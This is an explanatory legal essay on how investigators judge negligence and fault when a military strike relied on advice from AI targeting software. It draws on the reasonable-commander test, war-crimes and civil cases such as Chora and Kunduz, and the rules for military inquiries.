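# Judging Negligence When a Military Decision Relied on AI Advice

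## What an investigator must decide when AI advised the decision

Armed forces use software to help them choose what to attack. These programs, called decision-support systems, give a person analysis, predictions or recommendations but leave the decision to that person. When a strike that relied on such advice kills civilians, an investigator has to decide whether anyone was at fault, and how seriously. The investigator will apply the law of negligence, which deals with failures to take reasonable care, and the law of war, also called international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. Most of this law is older than the software.

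In a hypothetical case, a targeting cell is hunting a rocket crew at night. Its software marks a two-storey building as a command post, scores the identification at 91 out of 100, puts the building third on the night's target list and estimates that there are no civilians inside. The operator, who runs the system and passes on its output, forwards the entry to the commander, here the officer with authority to approve the use of force. She has about four minutes before the vehicles outside are likely to leave. She opens the one image attached to the entry, sees vehicles and an aerial, and approves the strike. By morning it is clear that the building was a clinic and that the strike killed eleven people.

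She followed wrong advice, but that alone does not make her negligent. The investigator needs to know what else she could have checked in four minutes and who set that limit. They also need to know whether she could rely on the score of 91 and whether the software had marked clinics as command posts before. The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, raised similar questions.

### What the software does, and where a person approves

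Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, group the functions of AI decision support systems into three kinds. A system can describe, by filtering and flagging information; predict, for instance where enemy troops will move; and recommend a course of action or a target. Military doctrine divides targeting into roughly four phases: setting goals, identifying and listing targets, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. They judge that using AI to set goals is still mostly an aspiration, but that the other phases already have working or near-term uses. Software nominates people or buildings whose data resemble those of known targets, and ranks them. It can estimate the civilian damage an attack would do, track a target until the attack,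 and help measure the damage afterwards.

The best-known examples are Israeli. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) describes Gospel, which combines data from drones, satellites and other sensors to inform rapid targeting decisions, and Lavender, which looks for combatants in patterns of behaviour. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) summarises a detailed 2024 article about Lavender in *+972 Magazine*. According to that article, the system rated most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 and proposed as a target anyone above a set threshold, and an operator then checked only that the person was male. The article's factual basis is disputed, and Wolf uses it as an illustration without endorsing it.

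When a decision-support system is used, a person still makes the targeting decision, whereas an autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A false identification by an autonomous weapon can therefore lead straight to an attack. Blanchard and Bruun point out that a false output from a decision-support system leads to harm only if a person accepts it and acts on it. Some systems can work either way. The US Patriot air-defence system, for example, has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and an automatic mode, in which it engages on its own.

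In practice several people approve, and each sees less of the raw evidence than the one before. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story by the monitoring group Airwars and the AI Now Institute, follows a fictional strike through six stages. An algorithm gives a man a risk score of seven out of ten, enough to class him as a member of the opposing army. An analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, cannot check the machine translations, skips part of the file and confirms the score. The system then writes an intelligence report, and unit command quickly signs off on it. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a US congressional hearing in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." An approval record proves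 who had authority, but it is much weaker evidence of what that person examined.

These systems are now in wide use. The largest is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US military. Its users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The Pentagon's AI chief credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. That is about 340 targets a day, but many teams worked at once, so the rate does not show how long they spent on each target. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that even before 2026, the US 18th Airborne Corps used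 Maven with twenty people to match an Iraq war targeting cell that had needed over two thousand support staff.

Other armed forces are moving the same way. British forces tried out a targeting system called ASGARD in Estonia in 2025 and said it cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) cites this case alongside the American and Israeli ones. *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes decision-support systems as fully integrated into current conflicts, whereas *What is Human in Judgment?* says most are still in research and development. Both can be true, since a few fielded systems can have many users.

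Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that the Maven software had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. An overall record cannot settle a single case, but given this one, an investigator cannot simply presume that a commander who followed the software took the safer course.

### Four cases, and the errors that nobody investigates

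Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can follow it or override it, meaning act against what the system recommended or warned.

| | The person followed it | The person overrode it |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice was right** | The strike hits a military target, or the commander heeds a correct warning and holds fire. | The commander ignores a correct warning and hits civilians, or rejects a correct nomination and the enemy escapes. |
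| **The advice was wrong** | The strike hits civilians whom the software marked as military, or a false warning lets an enemy go. | The person catches the error and nothing happens. |

A commander can mistakenly attack civilians by following wrong advice or by overriding right advice. Automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough checking, leads to the first error, and algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on the machine at all, leads to the second. Civilians can also die when a commander follows right advice, because the law of war permits some incidental harm around a genuine target.

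Inquiries usually begin with a death or a destroyed building, so investigators see a small and unrepresentative part of this grid. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system nominates 1,000 targets and 50 of the nominations are wrong. Staff reject 30 of the 50 and approve 20. Of the 20 resulting strikes, eight hit empty buildings and are never investigated, and 12 kill civilians. An investigator who reads only those 12 files will see no correct nominations and no errors caught by staff, even though the software was wrong only 5% of the time and staff caught 60% of its errors.

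Carelessness that does no damage also goes unrecorded. A commander who approves forty correct target nominations without opening an image is just as careless as when she approves the forty-first, which is a clinic, but only the forty-first leads to an investigation file.

An investigator should ask for the log of rejected recommendations as well as the file on the fatal strike. If staff had already rejected several clinics that the software marked as command posts, the unit knew or ought to have known of the danger. If there were no such rejections, the commander's trust in the software looks more reasonable, although Blanchard and Bruun warn that AI systems can fail in ways so hard to notice that people discover the fault only after serious harm. The records may contain little detail. Joseph Chapa, a former officer and scholar of military ethics, told the September hearing that it can be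 difficult to reconstruct how a complex system arrived at a recommendation.

### What the law of war asks of the person who approves

Three rules set most of the commander's obligations. Distinction permits attacks only on fighters and military objects; Queguiner, in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, locates it in Article 48 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids attacking a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Feasible precautions are the practicable steps an attacker must take to verify a target and spare civilians. Article 57 of the same treaty puts this duty on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who must do "everything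 feasible" to verify that the target is military.

In the clinic case, the investigator must mainly decide whether the commander did what was feasible to verify the target. She did not mean to attack civilians, and she never weighed civilian deaths against a military gain because the screen showed no civilians. She had only four minutes, which limited what was feasible, but Human Rights Watch argues that armed forces cannot excuse missing precautions by citing time pressure that they created by choosing an AI-enabled method. The pressure came from the enemy if the vehicles really were about to leave, but if headquarters had set a quota of approvals per hour, it came from her own side, and the investigator should examine decisions higher up the chain of command.

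Verification also starts long before a commander approves a strike. Wolf divides it into stages: deciding which classes of people or objects are lawful targets, choosing a method for sorting individual cases into those classes, choosing the features that method will use, and sorting the cases. Precautions apply at every stage. A commander can do everything feasible when approving a strike and still hit a clinic because someone, months earlier, let an aerial count heavily towards classifying a building as a command post.

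### Negligence, and why a wrong decision is not enough

Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person in the same position would have taken. Proving it in a civil court requires several elements, which lawyers count in slightly different ways. According to a casebook on the open platform H2O, American courts ask whether there was a duty, a breach of it, a causal link to the harm, a link close enough for the law to count ("proximate cause"), and harm of a kind the law recognises. To judge breach, a court also needs a standard of care, which is the level of care the law expects of someone in that role and situation.

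In the clinic case, the duty is clear because the commander decided on the attack and had to verify the target. The harm is also clear. The argument will be about the standard of care, breach and causation, and investigators can easily forget causation. Suppose she failed to open a second image that also showed only vehicles and an aerial. Opening it would not have changed the outcome, so even if she was careless not to open it, that did not cause the deaths.

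Whether there was a breach depends on the circumstances before the strike. H2O's *Breach of Duty* reproduces the test in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of the law on civil wrongs. Under that test, a person is negligent if they do "not exercise reasonable care under all the circumstances". The main factors are the likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of preventing it, and they do not include the actual result. Bombing a building nearly always risks severe harm, so reasonable care will nearly always require a quick check, such as spending twenty seconds opening a second image. Waiting half an hour for a drone is a heavier burden because the target may be gone by then, so reasonable commanders could disagree about whether to wait.

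Some wrong strikes will therefore happen without anyone being careless at the moment of approval. If identifications were right 98 times in 100 (an invented figure), 13,000 strikes would still include 260 on the wrong target. Whether that rate is good enough is a question for whoever accepted it. When eleven people are dead, it is hard to keep in mind that the approver may not have been careless, because people tend to judge the same decision more harshly when it turns out badly, a tendency known as outcome bias.

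Not everyone agrees that this reasoning should stay the same when AI is involved. The US Defense Department's 2020 ethics principles make human beings responsible for the "outcomes" of AI systems as well as for their use. The law professor Chris Jenks, in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* (2022), reads this as a possible departure from ordinary practice, which tolerates some uncertainty in war and accepts that investigators cannot always hold someone responsible. He imagines a human crew and an AI platform that each mistake a school for an enemy command post, and asks whether the same error could be reasonable for one and unreasonable for the other. His test is foreseeability. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen the error, nobody is criminally liable for the first accident, just as with human mistakes. But a commander who sends the same system out again after learning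 of the error could reasonably foresee a repeat. That test seems right for assigning blame, but an armed force can still owe the victims' families an explanation and compensation when no individual was at fault, and "responsible" in the 2020 principles can be read in that sense.

### From honest mistake to intent

Small changes to the facts change the commander's degree of fault. If she opened everything available in the four minutes and all of it pointed to a command post, she made an honest mistake. If she did not open the second image, which was one click away and showed a red crescent on the roof, she was negligent. If a liaison officer had told her that week that the software was confusing clinics with command posts in this district, and she thought of the warning and approved anyway, she was reckless, which means going ahead while aware of a serious and unjustified risk. If she knew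 it was a clinic and wanted it destroyed, she acted with intent.

Criminal law distinguishes more levels of fault. The *Model Penal Code*, the American Law Institute's 1962 template for US legislatures, has four, which The ALI Adviser sets out: purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. Negligence under the Code is harder to prove than civil negligence. The person must have failed to perceive a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and the failure must be a "gross deviation" from reasonable care. The commander might lose a civil case for skipping the second image and still not be negligent under the Code. Where a statute does not specify the level of fault, the Code requires at least recklessness, so a prosecutor would have to show that the commander was aware of the risk. Her screen, which showed the 91 and the estimate of no civilians, would be the main evidence that she was not.

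## The reasonable-commander test

Under the law of war's reasonable-commander test, an investigator asks whether a reasonable commander, with the information available at the time, could have made the same decision. If the commander's screen showed a command post and no civilians, the investigator has to start from that information, even if the rubble plainly showed a clinic the next morning. Judges and lawyers built the test from cases about a retreating army, a siege and an air campaign. None of those cases involved software that recommends targets, but several depended on a commander's trust in information from other people.

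### Where the wording comes from

In the autumn of 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic was retreating from Finland into northern Norway with Soviet troops in pursuit. He expected them to follow by land and sea, so his army cleared most of the population out of the province of Finnmark and destroyed its houses, bridges and ports. The Soviet forces did not follow as far as he had feared. In 1948 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried him and other generals in the Hostages trial, and the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949) reprints the ruling. The judges accepted that, in hindsight, the destruction might well have been militarily unnecessary. They acquitted him of this charge anyway, because they had to judge the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time". He had little information about Soviet intentions, and the cold and the short days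 had made air reconnaissance almost impossible. The judges therefore considered whether he had "acted within the limits of honest judgment", and American military lawyers still call this principle the Rendulic rule. The tribunal convicted him of other crimes.

In 2000, a committee reported to the prosecutor of the ICTY, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign. Its report used the phrase "reasonable military commander" for the narrow task of weighing civilian harm against military advantage. The committee thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably weigh the two differently, and that even commanders would not always agree in close cases. Later experiments found that experts do disagree when they make this proportionality judgment. The committee separately addressed the duty to verify targets, which it described as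 "high but not absolute".

Three years later the tribunal's judges applied reasonableness to both tasks in the case of Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb corps that besieged Sarajevo. They convicted him over a campaign of sniping and shelling against civilians. On proportionality, they asked what a "reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator" could have expected, making reasonable use of the available information. They also held that soldiers may not attack a person when it is not reasonable, in their circumstances and with the information they have, to believe that the person is a combatant. The second holding is closer to the clinic case, where the commander was wrong about what the building was and never had to weigh civilian deaths against the military value of a command post.

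Military manuals have adopted versions of this idea. When Britain ratified Additional Protocol I in 1998, it declared that commanders must base decisions on the "information from all sources which is reasonably available to them", and its manual on the law of armed conflict follows that wording. The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* requires decisions to be made in good faith, based on the information available and the circumstances at the time. A 2023 revision added that commanders must presume people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military targets. Under this presumption, the commander in the clinic case needed information that indicated a command post, and could not have justified the strike by saying that nothing on her screen suggested a clinic.

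### What the test asks

An outsider judges the decision, so the commander's own confidence does not settle whether it was reasonable. But more than one decision can pass, because the test is what a reasonable commander could have decided. Israel's Supreme Court explained this in its 2006 ruling on targeted killings, which *Reframing the Proportionality Principle* quotes. The judges asked whether the decision was one that a reasonable military commander "was permitted to make", not whether they would have made it themselves. They gave special weight to military opinion but kept the power to decide where the permitted range ends.

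Treaties and case law give little guidance on what lies inside that range. In *Proportionality under International Humanitarian Law*, Henderson and Reece point out that the treaties leave key terms of the proportionality rule undefined and that judges have done little to explain them. Henderson and Reece treat the standard as objective but qualified, because the imagined commander has the experience, training and understanding of operations that a military commander ordinarily has. The standard is therefore not that of an exceptional officer or of a civilian with ample time to review the file.

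The outsider must also consider the pressures on the commander. On 12 April 1999 a NATO aircraft bombed a railway bridge in Serbia just as a passenger train was crossing, and at least ten people died. A German analyst disputed NATO's account of how quickly this had happened, but the ICTY committee concluded that even on his figures the person guiding the bomb probably had less than seven or eight seconds to react. The crew then came round again and aimed a second bomb at the other end of the bridge, and it hit the train too. The committee recommended no investigation of either bomb, but its members disagreed about whether the second had involved recklessness. The second attack was a new decision, made after the crew knew that a train had been hit. A commander with four minutes falls between these two cases. She had time to open an image but not for a new drone flight.

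Only information that was available at the time counts, but that includes more than what the commander actually read. The Hostages tribunal took this view when it judged Field Marshal Wilhelm List, who had commanded German forces in the occupied Balkans. List said that he had been away from his headquarters when reports of mass reprisal killings came in. According to the Harvard Law School Library's *Transcript for NMT 7*, the judges held that a general cannot defend himself by claiming not to know what was in reports addressed to him. If the reports were plainly inadequate, he had to demand better ones, and failing to do so was "a dereliction of duty which he cannot use in his own behalf". By that reasoning, the second image on the target entry was available to the clinic commander whether she opened it or not. The analogy is limited because List's reports came in over months, while a modern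 targeting system may hold thousands of files about one district. A fact that nobody could have found in four minutes was not practically available to her.

Commanders must also look for information they do not yet have. The ICTY committee wrote that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence about targets, and must direct forces to use the technical means they have to identify those targets. It allowed commanders and aircrews some discretion over which resources to use. Similarly, an article on proportionality in Just Security says commanders get "a fairly broad margin of judgment" if they collect the information the law requires and assess it reasonably and in good faith. The article adds that this tells them very little about how to use the margin.

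The committee's response to the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999 shows how far it was willing to excuse reliance on other people's work. NATO missiles killed three people there because American officials had mistaken the embassy for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms-procurement agency. The CIA picked the target using a faulty method to locate the building, the databases that should have exposed the mistake did not have the embassy's correct address, and nobody caught the error in review. The committee thought that the aircrew bore no responsibility for a wrong target that others had given them, and that it was inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible because another agency had misinformed them. Because that conclusion was about criminal responsibility, an inquiry into negligence could still have asked the same leaders why the review depended on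 databases that all contained the same error.

The committee also warned against judging a force's precautions by a single failure. It wrote that a few failures did not necessarily make precautions inadequate if they had worked in a very high percentage of cases. Defenders of targeting software can fairly use this argument about the system, but it is less helpful in defending an individual commander, who may have skipped a unit's excellent procedures on the night in question.

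### Must a mistake be reasonable, or only honest?

The sources disagree about whether a commander's mistaken belief must be reasonable or only honest, and the difference could decide many cases. The Rendulic judges spoke of honest judgment, while the Galić judges asked what it was reasonable to believe. If the clinic commander sincerely believed that the building was a command post, but only because she had not looked at an image that showed a red crescent, her mistake was honest but unreasonable.

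Some lawyers hold that an attacker who makes an honest mistake does not breach the rule of distinction. The rule forbids making civilians "the object of attack", and a person who sincerely believes she is attacking a command post has not made civilians her object. Criminal law partly supports this view. Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a mistake of fact excuses a defendant if it means she lacked the state of mind the crime requires. Where the crime requires intent, even a foolish mistake can excuse her. These lawyers can also argue that battlefield information is poor and deceptive, and that a soldier who risks punishment for every unreasonable belief may hesitate when hesitation is fatal.

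A test based only on whether a commander's belief was honest rewards ignorance. A commander who opens every image and begins to doubt exposes herself to blame, while one who opens none can still claim an honest belief. The Hostages judges rejected this result. They held that General Walter Kuntze, List's successor, could not close his eyes to events around him and then claim immunity because he did not know about them. Even in acquitting Rendulic, they assumed that he had used judgment "after giving consideration to all the factors and existing possibilities". The duty in Article 57 to do everything feasible to verify a target would also mean little if a sincere belief were enough to satisfy it.

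Unreasonableness can also count as evidence of dishonesty. The European Court of Human Rights took this approach in 2016 in *Armani da Silva v. the United Kingdom*, a case about police officers who shot an innocent man they had mistaken for a suicide bomber. The court mainly asked whether the officers' belief was honest and genuine, but added that it would struggle to accept a belief as honest if the person had no good reasons for it.

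Much of the disagreement over whether a commander's mistake must be reasonable or only honest comes from differences in the inquiry's purpose. A prosecutor who has to prove intent must take an honest mistake seriously, however careless it was. An investigator looking into negligence must also ask whether the mistake was reasonable, because negligence is an unreasonable mistake or omission. Requiring reasonableness is also the better test when software gives the advice. Almost anyone who reads a clear display with a score of 91 will sincerely believe it, so a test of honesty alone would clear nearly every commander who followed the software's advice.

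### Chora: old signs and missing records

On 16 June 2007 a large Taliban force attacked Dutch and Afghan positions in the Chora valley in Afghanistan. Early the next morning F-16s bombed a walled family compound, or quala, that the Dutch task force had numbered 4131. Just Security's *Dutch Court, Applying IHL, Delivers Civil Judgment for Victims* reports that 18 people from four families died. Survivors and relatives sued the Dutch state, and the Hague District Court ruled in November 2022. According to the unofficial translation in Bamnios's *The Netherlands, Fighting in the Chora District (Afghanistan)*, the court asked whether the commander "could reasonably have decided" to use force on the information he had at the time, and it ruled out hindsight.

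Very little of that information survived. Duty officers had drawn a map of the fighting at 06:58 on 16 June. It marked enemy units near the compound with a red lozenge but did not show where they had been seen from. Around noon a Dutch platoon came under fire from roughly the compound's direction. The bombs fell between 03:10 and 03:43 the next morning, about 20 hours after the map was drawn and 15 hours after the platoon came under fire. The court noted that the Taliban had been advancing past the compound, so shots from nearby did not prove that anyone was fighting from inside it. It found no evidence that anybody had checked the assumption before the strike.

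A controller on the ground had confirmed the target before the aircraft attacked, and his report called the compound an enemy firing position. But he had confirmed only that the building in the pilot's sights was the one on the list, not that it belonged there. Similarly, a commander who approves a software nomination after checking only that the coordinates match has not checked whether the target should have been nominated.

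The state conceded that the two old signs alone could not have justified the bombing and that the commander had needed more recent information. It argued that he had probably had intelligence about Taliban leaders inside the compound, and that his staff had not recorded everything. The judges found this too vague. The state could not establish that the intelligence had existed or say when it had arrived, and it did not argue that secrecy prevented it from giving details. The court accepted that the commander had faced extreme danger and that time pressure mattered. But the fighting had died down hours earlier and the strike was deliberate, so the state had to explain as precisely as possible why he had treated a home as a military target.

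The state lost because it could not rebut the claim that the commander's information was insufficient. The judges therefore had to assume that it was insufficient, but they said they had not found this to be the case, and had not found that the compound was civilian. On 3 February 2023 the Dutch government announced that it would not appeal and would pay damages. The defence minister told parliament that the state had no further information to offer and that the armed forces were improving how they archived their missions.

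The judges did not rely on anything that people learned after the strike, so some Dutch soldiers were wrong to complain that the court had judged them with hindsight. Marten Zwanenburg, a professor of military law, makes a stronger criticism in the Lieber Institute's *Dutch Judgment on IHL Compliance in Chora District, Afghanistan* (2022). He argues that the case was decided by the burden of proof, and that the ruling places a heavy burden on armies to record and keep information during combat without explaining what they must record. He also thinks that the court was really analysing precautions, although it named distinction as the rule the state had broken. The ruling shows investigators that a state can lose because its records are missing, but missing records do not prove that a particular commander was careless. Several earlier inquiries, including the Dutch one, had found that the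 task force acted lawfully.

### Kunduz: an informant and a video

Two years after Chora, the German colonel Georg Klein had to decide whether to bomb a target near Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan. On the night of 3 September 2009, Taliban fighters hijacked two fuel tankers, which then got stuck on a sandbank in a river a few kilometres from the German base. Klein feared that the fighters would use them as bombs against the base. Video from aircraft overhead showed many people around the tankers, but only as dots, so nobody could tell a fighter from a villager. An Afghan informant, whom Klein's staff phoned repeatedly, said that everyone there was an insurgent. The American pilots suggested flying low over the site first to scatter the crowd. Klein refused and ordered them to bomb. The strike killed dozens of people, including civilians who had come to collect fuel.

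Germany's federal prosecutor closed the criminal investigation in 2010, after concluding that Klein had been convinced he was attacking only insurgents. Relatives of the dead then sued for compensation and lost at every level. In October 2016 the Federal Court of Justice held that German law on state liability for officials' misconduct does not cover the army's combat operations abroad. It added that Klein had not breached his duties in any case, because he had used the reconnaissance available to him and could not have recognised that civilians were present. In February 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Hanan v. Germany* that Germany had investigated the strike adequately, but it did not decide whether the strike itself was lawful.

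The prosecutor relied on Klein's honest belief, which was enough to exclude the intentional crimes in question. The Federal Court of Justice also treated that belief as reasonable given the information he had. Klein met both the honest-belief test and the stricter reasonableness test, which the Dutch state failed.

The facts account for part of the difference. Klein's information was minutes old and he had asked for it to be confirmed, while the signs at Chora were most of a day old and nothing showed that anyone had updated them. A home is presumed civilian in case of doubt, whereas tankers in Taliban hands were a plausible military target, so the doubt at Kunduz was about the people standing around them. Because there was a record of what Klein saw and heard that night, Germany could explain his decision in detail, while the Netherlands could offer only what the commander had probably known.

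The legal setting explains the rest of the difference between the two rulings. The Dutch judges required the state to justify a deliberate strike on a home and ruled against it when it could not. The German judges had evidence about one officer's conduct, found no breach of duty in it, and held that the claimants had no remedy under state-liability law anyway. The two results are therefore compatible, but they do not show that Klein was as careful as he could have been. Asking one informant the same question several times tests his consistency but does not supply a second source, and the video could not fill that gap because it showed how many people were there but not who they were. The low pass would have warned the fighters, but it would also have given civilians a chance to run. An investigator asking whether Klein did everything feasible to verify his target and spare civilians should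 press him hardest on why he refused the low pass.

A score that an AI system calculated from yesterday's imagery is like the red lozenge on the Dutch map, while a score from a live video feed is closer to what Klein had. Both might appear on the screen as 91, so an investigator needs to know when the system collected the data behind the number and whether the commander could see that date.

### Three views of the test once software advises

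Many lawyers and officers think the test applies to AI advice exactly as it applies to advice from a scout or an informant. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, argues that human judgment under stress has always been opaque too, because fear, memory, time pressure and imperfect information shape it. Software can at least log what it considered and which options it rejected, and that log is evidence for holding a commander to account. The Chora case makes this argument look attractive, because a time-stamped record of why compound 4131 was on the list might have won the case for the Dutch state or ended it sooner. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) makes a related complaint, that critics hold autonomous weapons to a stricter standard than the rule of distinction sets.

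The comparison with an informant works only if the commander can judge the source. Intelligence staff usually grade an informant's past reliability separately from the believability of a particular report, and they can ask him how he knows. A confidence score may blend all of this into one number, and running the same query again will usually return the same answer from the same data, much as Klein's informant did. DKI APCSS accepts a version of this point, saying that commanders must reasonably foresee the effects of what they use and that the ethical problem with AI is that its behaviour may not be predictable enough. So the test may well apply unchanged, but a commander who knows nothing about how the system performs will find it harder to pass.

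A second group of scholars worries that numbers replace the judgment that the test is supposed to examine. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that decision-support systems may reduce proportionality to arithmetic. She places them in a longer history of counting in war, which includes the "non-combatant casualty cutoff value" that US forces used for some years. This was the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needed a superior's approval, and it was meant only to refer hard cases upwards. She is concerned that commanders will anchor on such a number. If the cutoff is ten, an estimate of nine starts to feel lawful, although the law contains no such limit.

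Taylor Woodcock, a legal scholar whose work Dorsey cites, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. Proportionality is a standard that calls for judgment in each case, unlike a rule such as a speed limit, which anyone can apply by reading a dial. It requires comparing civilian lives with military advantage, which have no common unit. A machine-learning system predicts from patterns in past data, so it can show that an attack resembles earlier ones that people called proportionate, but it cannot weigh the lives at stake in this one. Woodcock concludes that software is unfit to recommend whether an attack is proportionate. She is also cautious about software that only supplies information, because errors, biases and opacity in the system can shape what commanders think they are weighing.

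Armies have used software for years to estimate civilian harm, and neither scholar argues that commanders must do without it. Their argument is also strongest where the commander has to compare values. Whether a building is a clinic is a question of fact, and a well-tested system might answer it better than a tired analyst. In practice, though, facts and values are harder to separate. In the clinic case, the software did not judge proportionality, but the question never came up because the software estimated that there were no civilians.

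The third view is that the test is sound, but nobody can yet say what a reasonable commander does with AI. Jenks and Roff argue in *AI Enabled Weapons* that a "reasonable person" standard can exist only if a military trains its people widely enough, and that the training must cover the circumstances and risks in which they may use a system as well as how to operate it. Unless peers can assess a fellow commander's actions, they write, the law of command responsibility cannot establish liability for what AI-enabled systems do. They would also hold the officials who review and buy such systems, rather than the commander, criminally liable for a violation that was objectively foreseeable when those officials approved the weapon.

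An Australian officer's article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, illustrates this gap with a story about a strike decision. At 02:47 a system built by an ally recommends a target with a confidence of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, the legal adviser has 30 seconds to advise, and the commander has never met the analysts who built the case. The article states that "the reasonable commander test still applies", but that published Australian doctrine does not yet set the operational standard for such a recommendation. The commander improvises a procedure that happens to work. A board of fellow officers who had all improvised their own procedures would struggle to judge whether this one was reasonable.

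Jenks and Roff write mainly about systems that act with considerable autonomy, where a commander may be unable to follow what each one does. With decision-support software, a person still approves each strike, and much of what that person should do is familiar. Officers without training in machine learning can agree that a commander with four minutes should open the second image, but they need that training to judge whether she should have trusted a score of 91 or what she should have asked about it. Peer opinion can also reflect bad habits, because if a whole force gets used to approving targets in 20 seconds, its officers may sincerely call that normal. Israel's Supreme Court gave military opinion special weight but left the outer limit to judges, and an investigator has the same reason to ask whether the common practice was itself careless.

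## Types of military inquiry and the degree of fault each requires

Suppose the commander in the clinic case fails the reasonable-commander test because she never opened the second image, which showed a red crescent on the roof. One strike can lead to a safety investigation, a civilian-harm assessment, a command investigation, a criminal investigation and a civil suit. These differ in purpose and standard of proof, so what happens next depends on who is investigating. She could lose her command without facing a criminal charge, and her government could still owe compensation for her mistake.

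### Inquiries that look for causes

A safety investigation is meant to prevent the next accident. The armed service appoints a board of specialists, who report what probably went wrong without having to meet a legal standard of proof. In serious accidents the board can promise witnesses that nobody will use their statements to discipline them, because an operator who fears punishment is unlikely to admit that he had stopped reading the screen hours earlier. Other investigators have to respect that promise. In the US Navy and Marine Corps, an officer running a command investigation may not use statements from a safety investigation or include them in the report, according to Semper Admin Portal's *Command Investigations*, a procedural guide for administrative staff. The board ends by recommending changes, such as a clearer display or a new checklist.

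This process is poorly suited to a strike on the wrong building. US accident rules cover friendly fire, but a missile that worked as designed and hit its aim point may not count as an accident. If it doesn't, nobody can offer confidentiality to the people who could best explain why everyone trusted a score of 91.

Britain's service inquiry, held under the Armed Forces Act 2006, also looks for causes. Defence authorities convene a panel to establish the facts of a serious incident, normally on the balance of probabilities, and to recommend how to prevent another. The panel does not assign blame. It can require service personnel to give evidence, which prosecutors generally cannot use against them in a service court, except when prosecuting offences such as lying to the panel. A British panel could report that the commander had not opened the second image, and that the display required a click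 to show it, without deciding whether she had been negligent. The service police would have to investigate that question separately.

In a civilian-harm assessment under the US Defense Department's 2023 instruction on civilian harm, the command responsible for the operation decides only whether US forces more likely than not killed or injured civilians, not who was at fault. Assessors work mostly from strike records, imagery and reports by outside groups, so they rarely need to protect witnesses. Their findings can lead to a public acknowledgement, a condolence payment that admits no liability, or a referral for investigation.

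### Command investigations

Most questions about individual fault go to a command investigation, which the Army calls an administrative investigation. *Procedures for Administrative Investigations and Boards of Officers* (U.S. Army, 2016), better known as Army Regulation 15-6, sets the rules. Any commander can appoint an officer to investigate most matters, but for an accident that kills someone, the appointing officer must normally be a general or have the power to convene the most serious courts-martial. A preponderance of the evidence must support the investigator's findings, meaning there must be more evidence for them than against them. If the system log shows that the second image never loaded but the commander remembers opening it, the investigator has to choose between the two accounts and explain the choice.

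The regulation also limits who can appoint and conduct an investigation, which matters when a headquarters chose the software. Officers should not appoint an investigation that will examine their own policies or decisions, so a general who set a quota of approvals per hour should not appoint one that will examine the quota. The investigator must normally outrank anyone whose conduct is in question. If a colonel investigating a commander concludes that the general's quota was the real problem, the colonel must report this so that someone senior to the general can take over that part of the investigation.

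Investigators may look beyond the individual to training, doctrine, resources and leadership, but they have much less power over outsiders. Commanders can order soldiers and federal employees to testify, but an investigator can only invite a contractor's staff, so the engineers who know why the software gave so much weight to an aerial can decline.

Witnesses in a command investigation are not promised confidentiality, but they can refuse to incriminate themselves. Article 31 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the US military's criminal code, requires questioners to warn anyone they suspect of an offence. The Naval Justice School's *JAGMAN Investigations Handbook* (2024) extends the warning to military witnesses suspected of improper performance of duty. After the clinic strike, investigators could have to warn the operator, the analyst and the legal adviser as well as the commander.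 Under the Army's regulation, investigators may not hold a witness's silence against that witness.

If a witness stays silent, a senior authority can grant testimonial immunity, a promise not to use the witness's statement against that witness. The U.S. Navy's legal manual, *JAGINST 5800.7G, CH 2*, reserves immunity for essential testimony and requires consultation with the Justice Department in cases involving national security. A strike that relied on classified software could easily be such a case. Investigators may have to decide early whether to obtain the operator's testimony or keep the option of using his statements against him.

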